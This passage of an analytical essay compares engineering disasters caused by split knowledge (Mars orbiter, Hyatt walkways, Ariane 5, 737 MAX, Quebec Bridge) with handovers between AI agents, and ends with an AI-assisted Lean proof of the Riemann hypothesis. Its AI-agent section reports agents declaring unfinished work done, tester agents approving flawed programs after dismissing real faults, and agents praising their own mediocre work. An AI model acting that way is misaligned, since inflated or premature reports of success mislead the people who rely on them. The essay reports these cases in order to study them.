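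The information that would have explained the discrepancy was already on Earth. The orbiter's computer, which used metric units, routinely calculated the effect of each firing and radioed the result home. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. If they had compared those figures with the file, they would probably have noticed that the two differed by a factor of about four and a half. After the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, and someone found the error two days later.

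A person with a wider view might have arranged that conversation earlier. The operations group had no systems engineer and was running three missions at once, and the navigators who had worked on the orbiter's development did not stay with it. The new navigators assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft with symmetrical panels. Henderson and Clark described a very similar mistake at Kasper. NASA's investigators wanted the team running the next mission to meet for 15 minutes every morning so everyone could hear what was happening. This would have given the team some of the same chances to overhear a problem as the ship navigators Hutchins studied.

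A program that refused any number without a unit would have caught this error, so advocates of modules can fairly argue that nobody needed to understand the whole mission to catch it. But someone had to think of adding that check before the flight. Once the orbiter was on its way, only people who understood both thrusters and navigation were likely to work out what the odd numbers meant.

### Two rods in place of one

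On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. One walkway hung at fourth-floor level, directly above another at second-floor level. In the original drawings, six steel rods ran down from the roof, through the beams of the upper walkway and on to the lower one. A nut and washer under each beam held it up. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, found this awkward to make and proposed replacing each rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower.

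Let P be the load that one walkway puts on one connection. With a single long rod, the nut under the upper beam holds up only the upper walkway, because the lower walkway's load goes straight up the rod. That nut carries

P.

With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper beam, so the nut under the upper beam carries

P + P = 2P.

It is like two people hanging from a rope. If the lower one lets go of the rope and holds the upper one's ankles instead, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's grip now has to support them both.

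The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports that, under the full load the design had to allow for, a connection on the lower walkway would carry up to 20,300 pounds and one on the upper walkway up to 40,700. The original design was also too weak, with about 60 per cent of the strength that the city's building code required, but it could have held the people on the two walkways that evening, who probably numbered no more than 63. After the change, the upper connections could support little more than the walkways' own weight.

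The fullest account of who told whom what is *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), an appeal decision that upheld the loss of the engineers' licences. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the structural work, testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design the connections. Havens took Duncan's drawings to mean that he had already designed them. Duncan's early sketches included some of the loads, but the final drawings omitted them. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2007) reports the engineers' argument that their drawing was only conceptual and that fabricators commonly design such connections.

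Handovers made the missing calculation harder to notice. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, two engineers who knew the background to the design left the firm early. Havens became too busy to finish its detailed drawings and gave them to an outside firm, which assumed that somebody had already designed the connection. Each party thought that another had done the calculation. Repeating information back, as doctors do in structured handovers, could have exposed this if someone at Havens had told Duncan, "We are relying on your design for this connection."

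Havens asked for the change by telephone. According to ASCE, the engineer agreed on the understanding that a written request would follow, but none did. When Havens submitted its drawings for approval, a technician at the engineering firm asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Smith also accepts that an architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound and that Duncan said it was, though the engineers maintained that the conversation had been about its appearance. The court concluded that Duncan had probably not done the necessary calculations.

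The engineers had one more chance to find the flaw in the walkways after part of the atrium's roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid them to check the design of the entire atrium. They reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but they had checked only the steel in the roof.

Duncan was in a position to see the whole, since he had the drawings and the training, and counting the loads takes a minute. Writing the load beside each connection would have made it much easier for the technician or the outside firm to do the count themselves. Without those figures, two people asked a sensible question, and both had to rely on the same engineer's unchecked answer.

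### An assumption from an older rocket

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Its makers had reused the design, including most of the software, from Ariane 4.

Part of that software lined up the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. The feature served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers left it in because they did not want to alter software that worked.

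While running, the software converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing larger than

2^15 − 1 = 32,767.

Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. When the number that rose with this speed went over the limit, the unit shut itself down and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

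The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. If two units fail independently, each on one flight in a thousand, both fail on one flight in a million. That calculation does not apply when the mistake is in the design they share.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the engineers had considered this danger and found seven variables that could cause such an error. To avoid overloading the computer, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct for sideways speed on Ariane 4. The partners on Ariane 5 then agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier met that specification, and no test of the unit used the new trajectory. Project engineers had planned to include the real unit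 in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use a software imitation instead.

Two small additions to the interface would probably have saved the rocket. The supplier could have stated the range of speeds for which the unit worked, and the customer could have supplied the trajectory. It is less clear that a person with a wider view would have helped. Several partners had taken part in deciding which variables to protect, and reviewers at every level had looked at the design. They could have read the justification, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board says that the assumption behind it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" by the volume of documents.

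### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of concealment structural secrecy. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. An organisation's structure can keep information from its members without anyone intending it. Specialists know things that people in other departments cannot easily interpret. Reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy, so managers see the conclusions without the doubts. Regulators depend on the companies they regulate to tell them what to look at. Adding documents can make the problem worse because nobody has time to read them.

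Vaughan's idea usefully corrects the habit of looking for someone who lied or broke a rule. It also explains why the orbiter's navigators could e-mail their doubts for months without the project's managers understanding how serious they were. But structural secrecy alone can't explain why one project fails and another succeeds, because every large organisation has departments, summaries and too much paper. People also keep some information hidden deliberately.

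### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both kinds of concealment seem to have contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In each case, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and a faulty reading could set it off.

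Boeing first designed MCAS for certain tight turns at high speed. It later extended the system to low speeds, which made it much more forceful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, describes in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) how unevenly knowledge of this change spread. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA in the table) certified the aircraft.

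| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's designers | The design of MCAS and the reasons for extending it | A sound assumption about how pilots would respond if it went wrong |
| People assessing its safety | Analyses of how the flight controls could fail | Consistent updates as MCAS changed, and an assessment of MCAS as a whole |
| The FAA board that evaluated pilot training | A draft manual with the information on MCAS taken out | Full awareness of what MCAS did |
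| The FAA office overseeing Boeing | Final responsibility for approvals, most of which it had delegated to Boeing staff | Enough experienced engineers, and enough knowledge of MCAS to judge Boeing's plans independently |

Someone who knew what all four groups knew would have had good reason to worry, because a forceful system depended on one sensor, and its safety depended on a quick response from pilots who had never heard of it. None of these facts is tacit or hard to understand. As with a hidden profile, the danger was obvious only when the facts were considered together.

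The certification rules made this less likely. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it has to reassess only the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects and with how systems interact. To apply the rule well, someone must know which areas a change affects, which already takes a good understanding of the whole aircraft. The reviewers therefore wanted the FAA to require that every change be assessed at the level of the complete aircraft, including its crew.

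The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, is much harsher about motives. It blames faulty engineering assumptions and poor oversight, but also a lack of openness by Boeing's management. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee's investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld the existence of MCAS from pilots and concealed a simulator test in which its test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the problem. A better form for passing on information would not have fixed that, because a reader can't easily detect an intentional omission, whether the writer is a company or an AI system.

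An ordinary handover between crews also failed. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same trouble on another flight. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and helped the crew. He had no controls to operate, which left him free to watch. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's log entry did not mention the procedure that had saved them, so the next crew could not learn about it from the log.

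### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule is a recent comparison. It first carried astronauts in June 2024, on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. Several thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station, and the capsule returned without its crew after 93 days in space. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) summarises the causes NASA's investigation found as hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to qualify the equipment for flight, and cultural problems. Aerospace America adds that NASA's wish for a second company able to carry astronauts sometimes overrode technical concerns.

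This is only partly the same failure. If managers heard the concerns and decided to go ahead, the information had reached them, and the problem was how they weighed it. Giving one person a complete picture would not have changed that person's incentives.

Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, is a closer match. The capsule read the time from its rocket too early, which set its clock about 11 hours wrong, and it burned too much fuel to reach the space station. Boeing had tested the mission software in separate stages, so no single test ran from before launch until after the capsule separated from the rocket. NASA later committed to reviewing every hazard related to the connections between systems and confirming the source of the authoritative data for each connection.

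### The engineer nobody checked

Giving one excellent engineer authority over everything might not have prevented these disasters. The Quebec Bridge, which was to carry trains across the St Lawrence River, had such an engineer, but it fell during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers.

Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, was among the most respected bridge builders in North America. In 1900 he approved lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. In a simple beam of fixed depth, bending grows with the square of the length, so even if each foot weighed the same, this change would increase the bending by

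(1,800 / 1,600)² − 1 ≈ 27 per cent.

A longer bridge also needs more steel, which adds to the load. But the designers used a weight estimate that was much too low. By the time Cooper learned the actual weight, workers had already fabricated much of the steel, and he judged the extra stress acceptable.

A Canadian government engineer had wanted an independent expert to review Cooper's specifications. Cooper objected that this would make him a subordinate, and the government gave in. The bridge company and the railway also relied on his reputation. In August 1907 a young inspector at the site, Norman McLure, reported that some of the main supports were bent and that the bends were growing. People at the site argued about whether the supports had been bent before they were installed. McLure finally travelled to New York to see Cooper, who telegraphed the bridge company's office in Pennsylvania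 to put no more load on the bridge. The warning did not reach Quebec in time, and the bridge collapsed that afternoon.

A royal commission blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and by the company's chief designer, Peter Szlapka. Everyone had known the decision was Cooper's, and he had received the most important facts, but nobody else had both the knowledge and the authority to say he was wrong. The technician at the Hyatt's engineering firm was in a similar position when he asked Duncan about the rods.

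Cooper was in poor health, worked from New York and had not visited the site for years, so people who favor having one person understand the whole project could argue that he didn't really have the whole picture either. This seems partly right, since he might have stopped work sooner if he had seen the bends himself. But he had the figures for the weight and still made the wrong decision. An overview helps people notice that two parts conflict, but it doesn't protect them from mistakes in their own calculations, and it can discourage others from checking.

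### Failures that investigators choose

These cases are an unrepresentative sample, because boards of inquiry meet after disasters and almost never after successes. Most complex projects divide knowledge just as thoroughly, and most of them work. Airliners are an extreme example, since large, divided organisations designed practically all of them and the Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the worldwide average at one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. NASA notes that JPL's interplanetary navigation had worked well for 30 years before the orbiter, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board says the review process that missed the fatal error had dealt with thousands of other problems.

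To see how much this matters, suppose that investigators find a serious gap in communication in 95 of every 100 failed projects. That sounds damning. But suppose they would also find one in 80 of every 100 successful projects if they looked equally hard. Learning that a project has such a gap then multiplies the odds of failure by only

95 / 80 ≈ 1.19.

A project's chance of failing would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because investigators don't spend months interviewing the staff of missions whose spacecraft arrived safely.

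Investigators also know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who had learned the outcome rated it as more likely than those who hadn't did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Someone who reads about the orbiter's navigators today knows which of their worries mattered, but at the time it was one discrepancy among many on a mission most people considered routine.

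The reports are still strong evidence that a gap at an interface can destroy a project whose separate parts are good. The orbiter's investigators linked the teams' poor communication to the loss by tracing the path from one file to the other and recalculating the trajectory with the right units. The Ariane board reproduced the failure in a simulation. But the reports provide almost no evidence about how often such failures happen, or whether putting one person in charge of the whole would prevent more failures than it caused.

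NASA published the orbiter investigators' findings about three weeks before a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, was due to reach Mars on 3 December 1999, hoping they would help save it. The investigators recommended checking the lander's units, training its navigators and improving communication between the teams. They also listed eight further concerns, including that its fuel might freeze. The lander was still lost. Later reviewers thought its legs had most likely jolted as they unfolded and the software had registered the jolt as a landing, shutting off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. This was another mismatch between two parts that each worked as designed, and the investigators had not listed it among their eight concerns.

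## AI agents that pass work to each other through text

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, until it judges the task finished. People who build teams of agents can come close to testing whether a better handover would have prevented a failure, because they can change the brief, give the same task to fresh copies of the same model and compare the results. Investigators can't rerun the mission of a lost spacecraft in this way.

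### Why an agent is a bounded worker

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Its context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around the model, called the harness, therefore has to resend the instructions and earlier actions with every call, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains. When the text no longer fits in the window, the harness has to leave something out or start again with a fresh copy of the model.

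A model's performance drops before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) describes "context rot", in which a model recalls details less accurately as its context gets longer. Each token can affect how the model interprets every other, so n tokens form n² pairs, or 100 million pairs for 10,000 tokens and 40 billion for 200,000. Models also have less practice with very long texts because their training data contains more short ones.

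An agent has limits similar to those of Ought's volunteers but starts from a much better position. A window of 200,000 tokens holds about 150,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read that much, or sixty of Ought's ten-minute turns, while a model reads it far faster. Every copy of the model also has the same trained knowledge, so a brief mainly has to convey what another copy has found out since the work began.

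### One agent that summarises its own work

The simplest design keeps a single agent going by a process called compaction. Claude Code, the programming agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, does it roughly like this:

1. The conversation approaches the limit of the context window.
2. The harness asks the model to summarise it, keeping design decisions, unsolved bugs and details of the code, and dropping repetitive output from tools.
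3. A new context window opens with the summary and the five files the agent used most recently.
4. The agent carries on from there.

The agent is handing over to a copy of itself that has only the summary. Anthropic warns that a summary can lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only later, and advises engineers to make sure it captures everything relevant before they shorten it. The harness in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) also saves a complete log outside the context window, so the agent can reread any part. This makes a bad summary much less harmful, but the agent still has to suspect that something is missing and work out where to look.

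Newer models seem to be better at choosing what to keep. In April 2026 Anthropic reported results on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for hard-to-find facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 per cent however large its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 scored 68 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 84 per cent with the same setup. Some of this difference may be because the Opus models are better at searching.

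Their notes on the video game Pokémon are more revealing. After 14,000 steps, an older model, Sonnet 3.5, had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones about caterpillar-like creatures, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders and had won three of the game's badges. In one file, it had listed lessons from its failures, including that a wall it had tested along its whole length was solid. A later copy that read this would not need to test the wall again.

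### A lead agent with subagents

Another design gives parts of the task to several agents at once. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, a lead agent plans the research, saves the plan in case the start of its context gets cut off, and writes a brief for each subagent. The subagents search in separate context windows and send back their findings. The lead agent then decides whether more research is needed, and another agent adds the citations at the end. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns only 1,000 to 2,000.

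A team of Sonnet 4 subagents led by Opus 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Few research tasks are easier to divide, since knowing one company's directors hardly helps in finding another's.

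The comparison also did not hold compute equal. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, which separate context windows made possible. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that subagents improved Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp by only 2.8 per cent over its best single-agent runs. The earlier comparison used a different test, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but teams may well help less as single agents get better at managing long tasks.

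Short briefs caused problems. For example, when the lead agent requested research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then had the lead agent state an aim, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear boundaries for each task. The subagents still could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked. Anthropic thought the design was a poor fit for most programming, which has fewer parts that can be done independently.

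### Decisions that nobody writes down

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, made a stronger objection the same month. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two subagents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One misunderstands its brief and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full request and the history of the work would help with such misunderstandings, but they might still draw the bird and the background in clashing styles, because neither can see what the other is doing.

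Yan's explanation is that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that writes code also decides how to handle unusual cases and which conventions to follow, usually without mentioning these decisions. Parnas wanted each module to hide a decision from the others, but that works only if the decision affects nothing outside the module, and a drawing style affects every part of the game. Yan therefore recommended using a single agent, or at least giving each agent the full record of what the others had done. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an invented example and Cognition's experience with its own product, and Yan gives no measurements.

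By April 2026, Yan had partly changed his mind (*Multi-Agents*, 2026). He still saw little practical use for groups of agents that all write code in parallel, but he found that it worked to have one agent write while others advised it. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Surprisingly, the reviewer does best when it has seen none of the earlier work. It then has to reason from the code itself, can question a bad instruction that Devin followed, and does not have hours of accumulated text in its context. Devin, which has the user's request, then decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

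Yan also found that agents are poor at judging what information other agents have. When Cognition let a weaker model consult a stronger one, the weaker model often misjudged when to ask and what to ask about. The arrangement worked much better when both models were strong. Managing agents tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and to assume that their subagents had the same information they did. Until Cognition's engineers worked on the problem, subagents did not pass on discoveries that mattered to the other agents. Yan expects better training to fix much of this.

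### A chain of sessions with shared files

The design closest to Ought's relay is a chain of agents that work one after another. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares it to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Without special arrangements, Opus 4.5 failed in two ways when asked to build a copy of Claude's website. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new agent might see that much of the site already worked and declare the job done.

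Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session prepare the project for its successors:

1. It writes a list of features the finished program needs, over 200 in this case, and marks them all as failing.
2. It starts a progress file and a version history, which records every change to the code and lets later sessions undo mistakes.
3. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress, leaves the code in working order, and updates the records.

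Each newcomer can tell from the list how much work remains, which Ought's players often had no way of knowing. But someone has to be able to describe the finished product as a list of features, which is much easier for a website than for a discovery.

Handing work to a new agent can even be better than letting the same one continue. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but starting a new agent with a written handover did. The problem largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so the engineers stopped using restarts. In a later report (2026), Anthropic describes a team of three agents, in which one plans, one builds and one tests. Before each stage, the builder and the tester agree in writing on what will count as finished. Asked for a program for making simple video games, the team produced one that worked, while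 a single agent's version looked reasonable but its characters did not respond to the controls. The team's version cost over twenty times as much, and the comparison was made by one engineer using one run of each.

When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer stopped dividing the building work into stages, and the agent worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The tester was still useful. For example, it found a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing.

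The largest demonstration combined a chain with a team. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000. No agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that the others would choose different ones, and added its finished code to a shared store. Each new session began by reading the progress files.

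This went well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, a large operating system, and all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini divided the problem by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the Linux files, chosen at random, while the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

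A human thought of this division, and it depended on having a finished compiler to compare against. The result was also a familiar kind of program. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the compiler expert Chris Lattner thought it resembled a "competent textbook implementation". Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not get the agents to overcome several remaining limitations. The project is strong evidence that bounded workers can build something large when automatic tests can detect their mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have come up with a new kind of compiler.

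### A catalogue of team failures

In 2025 Cemri and colleagues studied how such teams fail. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agents at work, using expert labellers who agreed closely, and then applied it to over 1,600 records from seven systems. The three groups of failures are poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that these correspond to the brief each agent gets, the handovers between agents, and the test for when the work is done.

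Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Later experience supports this only in part. With a better model, agents stopped finishing early, and engineers could do without some of the structure they had built. But in 2026 Cognition's managing agents still assumed that others knew what they knew. The catalogue also can't show how many of the failures came from working in teams, since even a single agent can misread its instructions or fail to check its work.

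### Why the million-step puzzle divides so well

The clearest success for splitting work into very small parts is still the Towers of Hanoi run by Meyerson and colleagues in November 2025. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Much stronger models working alone had managed puzzles of five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, before their success rate fell to zero. A worker that gets one answer in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. If workers vote on each move and an answer is accepted only once it leads by three votes, the chance of even one mistake in the whole run falls to about one in a thousand, assuming errors are independent.

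Making the tasks very small is important for the cost. Let s be the total number of moves, m the number each worker makes, c the cost of producing one move, p the chance of getting it right and k the lead an answer needs. The expected cost is roughly

c s k / (p^(m − 1) (2p − 1)).

If a worker has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, giving each worker 10,000 moves instead of one makes the run more than 10,000 times as expensive. Two workers would hardly ever produce the same correct list of 10,000 moves, so the voting would go on almost indefinitely.

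But the puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. A worker needs only the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, which fit in a short brief. Each step has one right answer, so it is easy to see when two workers agree. The researchers also knew every answer in advance, which let them measure the error rate on a sample and choose the lead accordingly. *LEAD* (2026) tries one-step splitting on a second puzzle, in which two rows of pieces change places, but there too only the position of the pieces is passed on. Someone planning a transit system can't describe the state of the work so briefly, and two good proposals for a route will rarely match word for word.

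Voting also makes things worse when most copies make the same mistake. If copies get a certain step right only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise agree on one wrong answer, a three-vote lead picks the right answer with probability

0.4³ / (0.4³ + 0.6³) ≈ 0.23.

Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of shared errors in their run, where one step needed 18 rounds of voting. They found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, so they discarded long or badly formatted answers before counting votes. Discarding these answers seems to have helped a good deal, but it can't correct an error that every copy learned in training.

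### Language models and hidden profiles

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave language models the kind of task that Stasser and Titus had given students. In one example, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out West City. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire is now blocking the truck, which rules out East Town. North Hill is the right choice because it still has a driveway, but it looks the worst to each agent alone.

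Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 per cent in groups and 73.3 per cent with all the facts.

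To find out why, Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, so the agents could combine the facts well once they had them. Telling them to share everything helped much less, raising GPT-4.1's score to 46.7 per cent on the three original tasks. A short procedure worked better. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the best evidence before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks to 80 per cent, even though no one told the agents that they had different information.

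Using more agents did not help. Discussion improved the score by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups had only a few tasks. Adding an agent whose job was to disagree roughly doubled GPT-4.1's score but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent, apparently because the Gemini groups were already sharing information well.

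These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But *Consilience* (August 2026) still describes the existing methods for teams of language models as only partial solutions. Forced disclosure is also much easier in these tasks, where each agent had a handful of short facts, than in real work. A subagent that has read 50,000 tokens would overload the other agents if it passed everything on.

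### Lost context or weak judgment

Much of what looks like lost context results from agents' weak judgment about what another worker will need. In the hidden-profile tasks, the group already had the information, but the agents failed to mention it or ask for it. Similarly, a summary loses a crucial detail because the model that wrote it ranked something else as more important. Part of the remedy is a better model, and part is a procedure that demands less judgment, such as Li and colleagues' rounds of discussion.

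Agents sometimes judge badly even when they have all the relevant information. Anthropic found that they confidently praised their own mediocre work. An agent assigned to test another's program would find a real fault, convince itself that the fault was minor, and approve the program. A longer brief would not have fixed this. The engineer fixed much of it by repeatedly comparing the tester's verdicts with his own and adjusting its instructions. This resembles an apprenticeship, except that it produced written instructions that every later copy of the agent could use.

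Giving the same model context it lacked shows roughly how much context matters by itself. When Anthropic let Sonnet 4.5 keep notes in a folder, its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related search test, rose from 60.4 to 67.2 per cent, so the notes removed about one in six of its failures. Better notes might have removed more, but a model that takes better notes is likely to be better at other parts of the task too.

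Judgment probably matters even more in open-ended research than in search, because a research report, unlike a formal proof, depends on its writer to say how weak the evidence is. An agent that praises its own mediocre work may well overstate its findings. A bounded worker who inherits the report could easily build on them, and may not have time to repeat the experiments.

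## Mathematical proofs found with AI and what their finders understood

A computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it, so researchers can use mathematics to test the one-mind view in stages. Someone may need to grasp the whole problem to find a proof, to be sure that it is right, or only to explain it. In 2026, AI systems helped prove enough hard theorems to compare these three possibilities.

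### How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and says that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π)

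for all x above 2,657. Up to a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. He had planned since his student days to work on it and had tried to learn every tool that might help. His timeline of the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, after some months of other work with Claude.

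The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields by showing that an equation cannot have too many solutions. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so (x − 3)² has the zero 3 twice. If a polynomial of degree d vanishes M times at each of N solutions, then

N × M ≤ d, so N ≤ d / M.

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that repeated vanishing has no obvious meaning for whole numbers.

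Alpöge says that he set the direction, to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified case, and found the part of the real problem that resembled that case. This led to the idea of imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X the chain should have about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. From then on, Alpöge says, Claude far outpaced him. He admits that he has little mastery of one of the main theories in the proof.

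On the one-mind view, a group misses steps like joining Stepanov's method to theta lifts when no brief includes both ideas. Here a person and a model could each see a large part of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. Alpöge may also have helped simply by being there throughout, since he remembered what had happened three weeks earlier, while a copy of Claude could know it only by reading a record.

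The formal proof, which Alpöge released as about 17 million lines of Lean, was far too long for anyone to hold in mind at once. Even at five tokens a line, it would fill a context window of a million tokens 85 times. According to Maier, volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, or about one for every 21 lines. Claude must have written the code in parts, presumably relying on the statements of earlier lemmas without rereading their proofs. Many workers who each saw only a part could have shared that job, but it is much less clear whether they could have decided which lemmas to prove.

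### Checking a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge did not publish a paper with the code. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to release it. Reading it once would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, at 300 words a page and 250 words a minute.

Nobody had to read it to know that the theorem was true. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches them to the checks that people then ran:

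1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The theorem uses the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and people read that definition by hand.
2. Does the code compile? All 175,187 files did.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, and not an altered version of it? Two separate comparison programs confirmed that it does.
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? Several independently written kernels accepted the proof too.

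On 21 November, the day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on university computers, which finished the same day without errors.

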